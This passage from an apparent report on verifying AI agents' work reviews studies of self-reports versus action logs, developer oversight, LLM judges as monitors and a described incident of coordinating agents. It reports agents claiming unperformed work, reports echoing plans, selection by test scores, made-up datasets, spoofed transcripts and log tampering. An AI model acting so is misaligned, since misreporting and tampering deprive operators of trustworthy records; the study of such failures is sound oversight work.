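Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 5,115 self-reports with the action logs of the same sessions. They matched each claim in a report to at most one action in the log, then calculated the share of actions that no claim matched, which they call omission. If the log has $n$ actions and the claims match $m$ of them,

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{m}{n}.$$

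The average omission was 90.6%, so on average a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Coverage is this low mostly because the reports are short. A report with four claims, the median, can match at most four of the median 59 actions, or 6.8%, so it must omit at least 93.2%. The median omission was 94.9%, or about three matched actions out of 59, so a typical report covers nearly as much as its length allows.

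Any summary has to leave out most actions, so omission alone is not a fault. The measure also gives every action the same weight. If an agent reads 58 files and deletes a folder, a report that mentions four of the reads scores the same on omission as one that mentions three reads and the deletion, but the operator would much prefer the second.

The omission rate was about 1.6 percentage points higher where developers later changed the agent's code, so omission is slightly more related to later corrections than the paper's abstract suggests. The difference is too small to help an operator recognize a bad session.

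Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also estimated how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report alone, which they call recoverability. They used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of a human reader. They sorted all actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. The model saw only the report and listed the types of action it implied, and the researchers compared the number of each type with the log. They scored the match with $F_1$, which combines the share of the listed actions that are correct with the share of the logged actions that the model listed. If the model lists $r$ actions, the log has $n$, and $k$ of them match, then

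$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{r + n}.$$

The average score was 0.20. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this to mean that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log, but length also lowers the score. If the model lists four actions for a log of 59 and gets all four right, it scores only $8/63$, or about 0.13. The model could not compensate by guessing, because its instructions prohibited adding actions just because an agent would be likely to take them. However, it gets full credit for "read a file" without identifying the file, which raises the score.

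Both measures show that a self-report can't replace the log, but they don't show whether the few claims in a report are correct, which matters more to an operator deciding whether to accept the result.

### Claims with no action behind them

Some claims in these sessions had no support in the log. The agent that reported passing tests had only searched through test files. Another agent reported that it had created a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the main program. Its log contained eleven commands that inspected an automated test run, then some file reads, but no command that created a pull request.

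Other agents gave numbers that nobody could trace. One reported modifying 39 files and another reported adding 62 tests, but the logs showed a handful of edits and a commit (a command that saves a set of changes). As with the miscounted to-do list, an operator can check such claims by counting the files or tests.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had hoped to measure how common unsupported claims are. If a claim named a file or command, a simple rule could search the log for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the rest, which came to 52.8% of all verdicts. To check the model's verdicts, the researchers coded 99 of these claims by hand without looking at its answers.

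| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model found 67% of the claims supported and the human coder found 36%. They agreed on 55 of the 99, or 56%, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two judges who handed out verdicts at random, in the same proportions as these two, would agree about 45% of the time:

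$$\frac{66}{99} \times \frac{36}{99} + \frac{33}{99} \times \frac{63}{99} \approx 0.455.$$

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.556 - 0.455}{1 - 0.455} \approx 0.185,$$

which is poor by any usual standard. The disagreements mostly went one way. The model accepted 37 claims that the human rejected, and rejected only seven that the human accepted.

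The 67% and 36% rates apply to the sample, not to all claims. The sample contained only claims that the rules could not place, so it left out the ones that are easiest to trace. The researchers also drew claims from each category of the model's verdicts, so the mix may not match that of the full set. Across all claims, the rules and the model together found 35.3% unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich consider this a lower bound because the model was lenient, and they draw no conclusions from it.

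This result is a reason to be wary of having another model do the checking. In this sample, the human agreed with 26 of the model's 33 rejections (79%) but with only 29 of its 66 approvals (44%). A claim that such a model rejects is therefore worth checking, but its approval is weak evidence that a claim is correct. When a report contains only four claims, the operator may as well check them all by hand.

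Other models may do better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. Automatic checkers are also not always lenient. The detector that Yang and colleagues built was stricter than their human annotators about the file that an installation command should have created. Haiku did well at the easier task of listing the steps an agent had said it would take, and 81% of the steps it listed were in the text. That task requires reading one passage, whereas judging a claim requires comparing it with a long log. An operator who relies on a model to judge claims should first test it on claims they have judged by hand. It would also help to know how often two people agree about such claims, which the paper doesn't report.

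### Reports that resemble the plan

An agent that departs from its plan may still write a report that reads like the plan. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each session's plan $P$, log $L$ and report $R$ into sequences of action types. They then used the longest common subsequence, or LCS, which is the longest series of types that appears in both sequences in the same order, with or without other types in between. Their measure of how far the agent departed from its plan is

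$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{LCS(P, L)}{|P|},$$

and their measure of whether the report resembles the plan more than the log, which they call repair, is

$$\text{repair} = \frac{LCS(R, P) - LCS(R, L)}{|R|}.$$

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads two files, edits one and stops. If it then reports that it read the file, edited it and ran the tests, all three reported steps match the plan, but only two match the log. Divergence and repair are both one third.

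In the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, the median repair was zero and 38.7% of sessions had positive repair, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55), and where agents had departed furthest from their plans, most reports looked more like the plan than the log.

Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so any series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log. Repair can therefore be positive only if the agent has departed from its plan, whatever the report contains. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich allowed for the lengths of the three sequences and found almost the same relationship, but this does not remove the part that follows from the definitions. Repeating the calculation with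 reports swapped between sessions would show how much of the drift is real.

Positive repair also doesn't mean that a report is false. If the agent in the example ran the tests first and then read and edited the file, each of its three claims is true, but the report lists the steps in the order they were planned. The operator would still want to know the actual order, because the tests ran on the old version of the file.

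### What developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. More than a quarter of the sessions come from SWE-chat, the public collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies are not independent.

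GPT-5.4 also needed checking, but unlike the lenient judge, it was too strict. It first found 29,896 episodes, then discarded 46% of them in a second pass. In many of the discarded episodes, it had flagged something the developer never objected to. In others, it had flagged work as missing that could have been done outside the recorded conversation. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and accepted 93%.

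| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Used a faulty command or tool call | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. Most of the misreporting was claiming success too early. In one session, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete and working. The agent went through its list and reported that all ten tasks were done. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database lacked the column for it.

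The 22.6% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport their work. A false report that fooled the developer produced no complaint and is not in the data. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes per developer message fell, while the share that involved misreporting grew. That share can grow without any increase in misreporting if other problems decline faster. When Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents in code editors and agents on the command line, the growth was too small to distinguish from chance.

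Only 1,504 episodes, or 9.3%, had a visible resolution. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The 3.0% figure doesn't show how often agents correct themselves overall, because the study counts an episode only if a developer objected and so leaves out mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed before anyone complained.

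Most of the mistakes that developers caught wasted their effort and reduced their trust but did not damage the project. The researchers classed damage as hard to reverse in only 11 episodes. In one, an agent repeatedly changed the settings of a service that stores user accounts, and the developer complained that it had destroyed existing user data.

After a session with at least one such episode, the next session in the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. An operator who has just found a problem therefore has some reason to check the next session more closely, although some projects may be harder for agents throughout.

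Session data cannot show what a developer read or thought. If a developer says nothing after a report, they may have checked it and found it correct, fixed an error in their editor, or never looked. Tang and colleagues point out that developers are more likely to fix small coding errors silently than to say nothing when an agent violates an instruction, so the shares in the table are probably skewed towards problems that people complain about.

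### How developers say they check

Logs don't record all checking, so researchers have to ask developers about the rest or watch them work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and describe four forms of oversight in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*.

Before giving an agent a task, developers set limits on it, such as a list of things it must never delete, and wrote standing instructions about the project. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this a priori control. Developers also drafted a plan with the agent, split large tasks into small ones and sometimes wrote some of the code themselves to show what they wanted, which the paper calls co-planning. Real-time monitoring, or watching the agent as it works, was rare. Most developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, perhaps because their tasks were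 small and finished quickly. They talked most about post hoc review, which means checking the result afterwards.

Developers found this review hard because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how the agent's code was organized just to change a font size. Others complained that they had to start the review again after each correction, since an agent asked to fix one thing may change several. How much they checked depended on what the code was for. One developer working on a larger system read and approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

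To save time, many developers took shortcuts, such as judging the work by the plan. "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" said one developer, who looked at the plan and skipped the steps in between. But agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps. If agents also tend to report what they planned, a developer who compares the report with the plan will find a match even when the agent did something else.

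Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Several recognized that this depends on the quality of the tests. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the participants who left hidden defects in their code had tests that passed. Relying on passing tests is more reasonable if a person has reviewed the tests and knows what they cover. It is least reasonable when the agent wrote both the code and the tests, because an agent that misunderstands the task can build the same misunderstanding into both.

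Another habit was skimming. One developer looked over the names of new functions to see whether each was needed, and checked that the agent's changes matched its explanation. This can reveal an unnecessary function, but comparing the changes with the agent's own explanation won't catch a wrong assumption that appears in both.

The less developers knew about an area, the more they tended to trust agents in it. One used an agent to write a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Even reading every line, someone so new to the language would probably catch only a small share of any errors. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed, though two agents may well misread an unclear prompt in the same way.

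Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than a person can read, rather than as laziness. That is fair for large code changes, but an operator who has thirty rows and their source has less need for shortcuts.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 described agents from mid-2025. Developers can explain in interviews why they skip a check, but interviews can't measure how often they skip it or what problems that causes them, and developers can't report errors they never noticed.

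Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched developers work rather than relying only on what they reported. Four engineers at a software company in the Philippines used Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that copied data between Excel files. They paid close attention while planning, and three of them checked which files were in the folder before they began. Once the agent started working, two looked away from the screen until it produced a result or a question. A third, looking at the agent's output, made the remark that became the paper's title.

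At the end, the engineers cared mainly about whether the Excel file was right. One noticed inconsistencies in the file and had the agent correct them. None could later say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first function did. Catalan and colleagues see this as a worrying loss of engagement, and it is for a script that someone will maintain or run again on other files. But if the operator needs the Excel file only once, checking every cell is a better use of time than counting functions. The study doesn't show whether the engineers checked the file well, because the researchers did not plant errors in it.

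### How often people approve an agent's actions

How developers answer approval prompts is easier to study than what they read, because the harness records each answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives an approval rate of 97%. Flowhat (2026), a blog post from March, quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

A high approval rate can result from careful review as well as carelessness. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads each one closely will approve 97. The rate also excludes users who have turned the prompts off, an option that Anthropic describes as unsafe in most situations.

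A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative, because it shows how many of them people miss. According to Hyrax, citing results Anthropic published with the change to auto mode, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier that replaces most prompts in auto mode stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%.

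That hit rate is far below the 55% to 75% typical of people who check spreadsheets. But a spreadsheet reviewer is looking for errors, while someone who answers a prompt usually wants the agent to continue working. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, so an independent test would be valuable.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans agents propose, and concludes that developers read plans carefully but click through prompts by reflex. This fits what Catalan and colleagues saw. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show how well people spot wrong plans. None of these figures is about checking a finished result.

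### When agents produce more than colleagues can review

In many companies, a colleague reviews each pull request before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

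The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company handled most of the extra reviews with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
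| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed rose much faster than the percentage did, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 99 of them (32%) had no human review, nine times as many as at the start.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and handled the extra load by approving more without comment. This is only indirect evidence of shallower checking, because a reviewer may read the code carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment.

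He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures depend on someone noticing the fault, and people who review less may notice less. The researchers acknowledge that the measures don't capture incidents, undiscovered defects or code that is hard to maintain. The company placed no limits on AI use, so its experience may be more extreme than that of most companies.

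Estimates of how often people review AI-assisted code in open-source projects vary. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal review by another person, and the rate for those with AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the open-source pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. The rate evidently depends heavily on which projects and contributors a study includes.

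Developers who review code may still be dissatisfied with how thoroughly they did it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a July and August 2026 survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of those who answered the question, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Asked how this had changed since AI began writing code, 47% said it happened more often and 19% said less often.

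Reviewers also often lacked evidence of adequate testing, and 40% said pull requests came without it at least half the time. AI may not be the cause, because 34% said this had become more common and 34% said less common. Reviewers reported a clearer increase in authors who could not explain their own code: 49% saw this more often than before and 26% less often. One interviewee said that when he asks authors why they did something, they answer that the AI did it and they left it that way. If the author hasn't checked the agent's work, the reviewer may be the first person to read it, and has no log of how the agent produced it unless the author shares one.

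Reviewers who used AI to help them reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, possibly because people with too much to review are the most likely to try it. Even so, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse. Newman and colleagues had no measure of missed errors to compare with these opinions, and only 9% of the people they contacted took part.

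## Where reading the log is not enough

A reviewer who has the complete log and understands every entry can still accept a wrong result, because some faults don't appear in any single entry. The evidence may be in another run that the reviewer never sees, or in two entries that look fine separately but contradict each other. A research conclusion can also be worthless even when every step leading to it is correct.

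### Choosing the best of many runs

Suppose an agent is looking for a way to sort items into two equally common classes, and it tries a method that is no better than guessing. On a test set of 1,000 items, the method has only about a 3% chance of getting 53% or more right. But if the agent tries 20 such methods, the chance that at least one reaches 53% is

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46.$$

If the agent reports only the best of its 20 runs, the log of that run is genuine. Every command ran, the output gives 53%, and the report repeats the figure. The result is worthless because the agent picked the highest of 20 scores, and this log doesn't show the other 19. An operator can ask for the logs of all the runs, or try the winning method once on new data, where it will probably fall back to about 50%.

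Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this fault and three others in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. The other faults were choosing easy benchmarks (standard test sets), letting test data leak into training, and reporting only the most flattering measure of success. The researchers invented a task so that it could not have been in the models' training data. In this task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

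Machine learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They build a method on the training data, choose between versions on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version works on new data. Choosing between versions by their test scores tends to make that estimate too high, because the best score is often partly luck.

Both systems compare their finished experiments and pick one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that did not use test scores would make the same choices as before.

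| System | Experiment chosen, by training and validation scores | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best of the five | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst of the five | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best of the five | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst of the five | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 choices. Both systems evidently used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. A person who read only the record of the chosen experiment would see a good test score and no sign that the system had used that score to choose the experiment.

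The tests for the other faults gave milder results. To test for leakage, the researchers mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test items, so that an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. They found no case of a system training on the test data. But in four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 scored 97% or more because it had used a smaller data set, or one it had made up, instead of the one supplied. The final papers sometimes didn't mention this. The log of a single run is enough to detect the substitution, because a reader can see which data the code loaded.

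When the systems had to choose four of 20 benchmarks, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of runs, however the list was ordered. When the prompt gave the best earlier score on each benchmark, The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the prompt left those scores out. Neither system seemed to pick measures of success because they made its results look better, though Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first.

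Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find the four faults. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of them faulty. It was right 51.4% of the time with only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For selection by test score, the share of faulty projects it recognized rose from 32% to 67%. The logs made this possible because they covered all the experiments, not just the reported one.

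Even with the logs, the auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects. It recognized 78.3% of the faulty ones, so if only one project in ten had a fault, the share of flagged projects that were really faulty would be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.783}{0.1 \times 0.783 + 0.9 \times 0.30} \approx 22\%.$$

The researchers also inserted some of the faults by hand, because leakage and misuse of measures were too rare in the systems' own work. For leakage, they altered the logs to match. It is hard to know whether natural faults would be easier or harder to find.

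### Contradictions that nobody acts on

A single run can also contain a fault that no entry shows by itself. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied (72%), an output or message contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. Agents acted on the contradiction in only seven runs. In 41, the contradiction was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

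A person who checks one entry at a time can make the same mistake. A note that some distances are simulated is harmless if the agent later replaces them with real ones, and a report that the gyms are verified is plausible to someone who has forgotten the note. The fault is visible only when the two are compared, and a log with 59 entries has

$$\frac{59 \times 58}{2} = 1{,}711$$

pairs of entries. Nobody compares them all. A careful reader instead keeps a short list of the facts that the answer depends on and compares each new entry with the list. In the 88 runs where Wang and colleagues could count steps, the median distance from the original fault to the visible failure was 5.5 steps, but the longest was 126.

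The figure of 72% probably overstates what a reader would notice. A language model annotated the runs, searching each for the cause of a known failure. The study includes no successful runs, which may also contain outputs that contradict something the agent believed at the time. An operator doesn't know the outcome in advance and has to decide which contradictions matter. The researchers report no figure for how well the annotations agree with a person's. They checked by hand only the 11 runs where the model placed the original fault later than an existing human label did. However, the two placements were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs.

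An agent can also respond to a problem without solving it. Agents responded to a problem in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. A reader who sees a log entry such as "that failed, trying another approach" should therefore check whether the agent also dropped the wrong assumption.

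Some final answers did not come from an agent. Wang and colleagues searched the text of 58 runs by Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the directing agent, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. This result is solid because it comes from a text search rather than from the annotating model. People had previously labelled each run with the agent they blamed for its failure, and in 21 of the 25 they had named an agent other than the director. Those agents may well have made mistakes, but they did not write the wrong final answer.

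### Finding the step that caused a failure

A reader can find a suspicious step in the log but can't tell from the log whether the run would have succeeded without it. To find out, someone has to change the step and let the agent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026) do this in *ReplayRCA*, using a simulated online shop where an agent handles refunds, product recalls and stock records. Their program restores the shop to its exact state before a chosen step and carries out a different action. The same agent then continues on its own from there, in five separate runs.

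Agents don't behave identically each time, so some of these continuations would succeed without any correction. The researchers therefore run a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same procedure five times. They call the difference causal repair:

$$\text{causal repair} = \text{success rate after the new action} - \text{success rate after the original action}.$$

As a placebo, the researchers picked steps at random and continued the runs from there without changing anything. Every original run had failed, but 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Someone who corrected a step, reran the agent once and saw it succeed could easily credit the correction even if it had no effect.

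The researchers asked 13 language models to propose one correction for each of 62 failed runs. In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Most of the models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two other models went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order it had not read. It then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none for the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then succeeded in none, compared with three for the placebo.

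Two steps in a log could both seem decisive even when they are nine steps apart. Canale and Soulis explain why, using an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting either step can make the run succeed, so a successful correction doesn't identify the original cause. Correcting step 40 is enough for an operator who only wants the customer to get the right amount, but an operator who plans to use the agent again needs to know about step 5.

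Five continuations is also a very small sample. If both actions in the step 34 comparison were equally good, all three successes would still fall on the correction's side by chance one time in twelve. The averages over all 62 runs are more reliable. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 points, but in five of the runs no model's correction worked, and the researchers note that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

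Few operators can use this method on real work, because it requires returning the system to exactly the state it was in before the step. An operator can restore files from a copy but can't take back an email or a payment. When the data set is small, it is usually quicker to correct the wrong rows and look for the cause only if the same error appears again.

### Correct steps and a rejected result

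Someone with enough records can find the faults described so far, but research can also fail in ways that only an expert would recognise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing time for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and people who had written the original papers then reviewed the result.

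The agents did all the engineering without help, except that the researchers had to repair one fault in the harness. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed problems with their computing environment. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents saved, and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment. The agents also supplied a script to reproduce every result. Someone who compared the commands with the reported figures would have had little reason to object.

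The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One question was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was designed for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The log would support the finding that each test failed, but not the general conclusion, which also covers signals the agent never tried.

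The other question was about the personalities language models can adopt and how to control them. The reviewer, David Africa, thought the agent had hand-picked the five personality traits it studied and had given little justification for its small training set. He also found the choice of experiments bizarre. To see these faults, a reader has to know what a good experiment on the question would look like, and the commands and their outputs don't show that.

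Some of the relevant facts were in the records. Anyone could have read from the times in the log that the agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. But five hours might be plenty for an easy question, so a reader needs to know the field to tell whether this was a fault. Other failures took no judgement to spot, such as both papers running onto a tenth page when the conference allowed nine.

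Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own ideas about how to answer the questions and knew that an AI had written the work. The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and nearly all the same failures appeared. Newer models may do better. The study still shows that a clean record of honest, working experiments can lead to a paper that experts reject, and an operator who lacks their expertise can't make up for that by reading more of the log.

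### Too much to read

Sometimes the record is too large to read by hand. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

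Three people who each work eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them. That is about seven seconds for each of 70,000 items, with no time left for the agents' own logs. The investigators therefore used AI models to help them and concentrated on particular questions, such as whether the agents knew that their behaviour was unwanted, how they reasoned about helping each other, and what deception they engaged in. They pieced together the main events and formed a general picture of the agents' reasoning on these questions. The investigators had to assume that the models helping them would not sabotage the work, though they had no strong reason to suspect this.

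According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs. Trusting a log over an agent's self-report makes sense only if the agent can't write to the log. If it can, the entries are only as reliable as the agent, and reading them carefully doesn't help.

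OpenAI, the company under investigation, also partly set the limits of the record. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the incident period as July 7 to 13, though Redwood Research's web version of the report lists dates from June 26 onwards as in scope. OpenAI redacted some information, but the investigators state that none of it was important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

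The largest open question is why the agents behaved as they did. Even a complete log of their actions would not be enough to answer it, because the log doesn't cover their training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether a developer's countermeasures would address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

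A large volume of work matters less when a program can check it exactly. A proof assistant such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, so nobody has to read the steps. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and judge whether the theorem is interesting. If the proof is written in ordinary prose, a person also has to read every step.

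### Can models do the reading?

Language models may be able to read logs that are too long for people. The best evidence comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. The logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 125,000 hours, or more than 60 working years, to read them.

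The researchers searched 2,184 logs from four of the benchmarks using Docent, a tool in which a language model looks for behaviour that fits a written description. It identified agents that had found the benchmark's answers online, typed plausible results into their code to pass a test, or booked a flight with the wrong credit card. The benchmark scores had not revealed any of this because they record only whether the agent completed the task.

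The most serious fault Kapoor and colleagues discovered was in the testing itself, on TAU-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline customers. Its official software included an agent whose instructions contained worked examples, and some of these were test tasks, so the agent had seen test material before it began. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending $1,000 on the runs, and they had to discard all the results. Someone reading a single log would have seen ordinary worked examples, because the fault is visible only when the examples are compared with the test set. A simple search for the test tasks in the file of examples would have found it before the first run.

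People checked samples of the logs that Docent had flagged, using one description for each of three benchmarks. They agreed with 87% of 49 flags in one sample, 94% of 36 in another, and all 31 in the third. These are good results, but they don't measure how many faulty logs Docent missed. The researchers checked only the flagged logs because finding a missed fault means reading long transcripts in full. For one description, they also compared GPT-5, the model that did the searching, with Claude Sonnet 4. The two mostly agreed, but that isn't reassuring if both models tend to miss the same faults.

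The online shop experiment gives some idea of how often models miss a failing run. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs step by step, without knowing how they would end, and allowed each model to replace one action per run. The models intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 runs that were heading for failure, but in only one to eight of the 25 that were going to succeed. They did far better than people did in the experiments with agents' logs, though the tasks are not comparable. Canale and Soulis had selected runs that failed or succeeded consistently, which probably made the two kinds easier to tell apart.

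The models were worse at choosing what to do. Their interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by 31 to 46 points, so many of those runs still failed. GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by 45 points when it saw the whole run and knew it had failed, but by only 31 when it had to judge the run as it happened. An operator choosing a model to watch an agent should therefore not base the choice on how well it explains known failures.

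Judging the quality of research may be harder for models than spotting a wrong refund. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers named many of the weaknesses that the human experts later raised, including the hand-picked traits. But they listed these serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but this doesn't show good judgement, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

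Models find faults in large logs that people would not have time to find, and a person can confirm a flagged fault by reading a few entries. A log in which the model flags nothing is much weaker evidence, especially since the judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested approved many claims that a person rejected. An operator can roughly estimate how many faults the model missed by reading a random sample of the logs it passed. As with the rows of a table, a sample with no faults only puts an upper limit on the fault rate.

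## Designing logs that a person can check

How hard a log is to check depends largely on choices made before the run, such as which details the harness saves and how large a task the operator hands over. Better choices take little effort when the task is small, and careful reading afterwards can't replace an entry that the harness never wrote.

### What an entry has to contain

Suppose an agent looks for failed jobs in the table from the backup example, and the log contains this entry:

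```
06:14  Checked backup statuses. OK
```

A reader can't tell which file the agent read or how it searched. It isn't even clear whether "OK" is the output of a command or the agent's own verdict. A better entry for the same step would be:

```
entry       3
time        2026-10-07 06:14:09 UTC
written by  harness
command     grep -v ',OK,' backups.csv
input       backups.csv, 25 lines,
            last changed 2026-10-07 03:52:40 UTC,
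            hash 9f3c61...
exit        0
errors      none
output      2 of 2 lines
            no,job,status,minutes,gb
            21,orders,NOT OK,2,0
```

The time in a log entry shows whether a command ran before or after another event, such as the agent's last edit to a program it was testing. The reader needs the exact command because a paraphrase like "searched for failed jobs" could describe a good search or a bad one.

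Because an input file's contents can change while its name stays the same, the log entry also gives the date of the last change and a hash, a short code that a program computes from the contents. If the operator's own copy has a different hash, it is a different version of the file. In the stale download described earlier, the date would have shown that the agent was reading yesterday's table.

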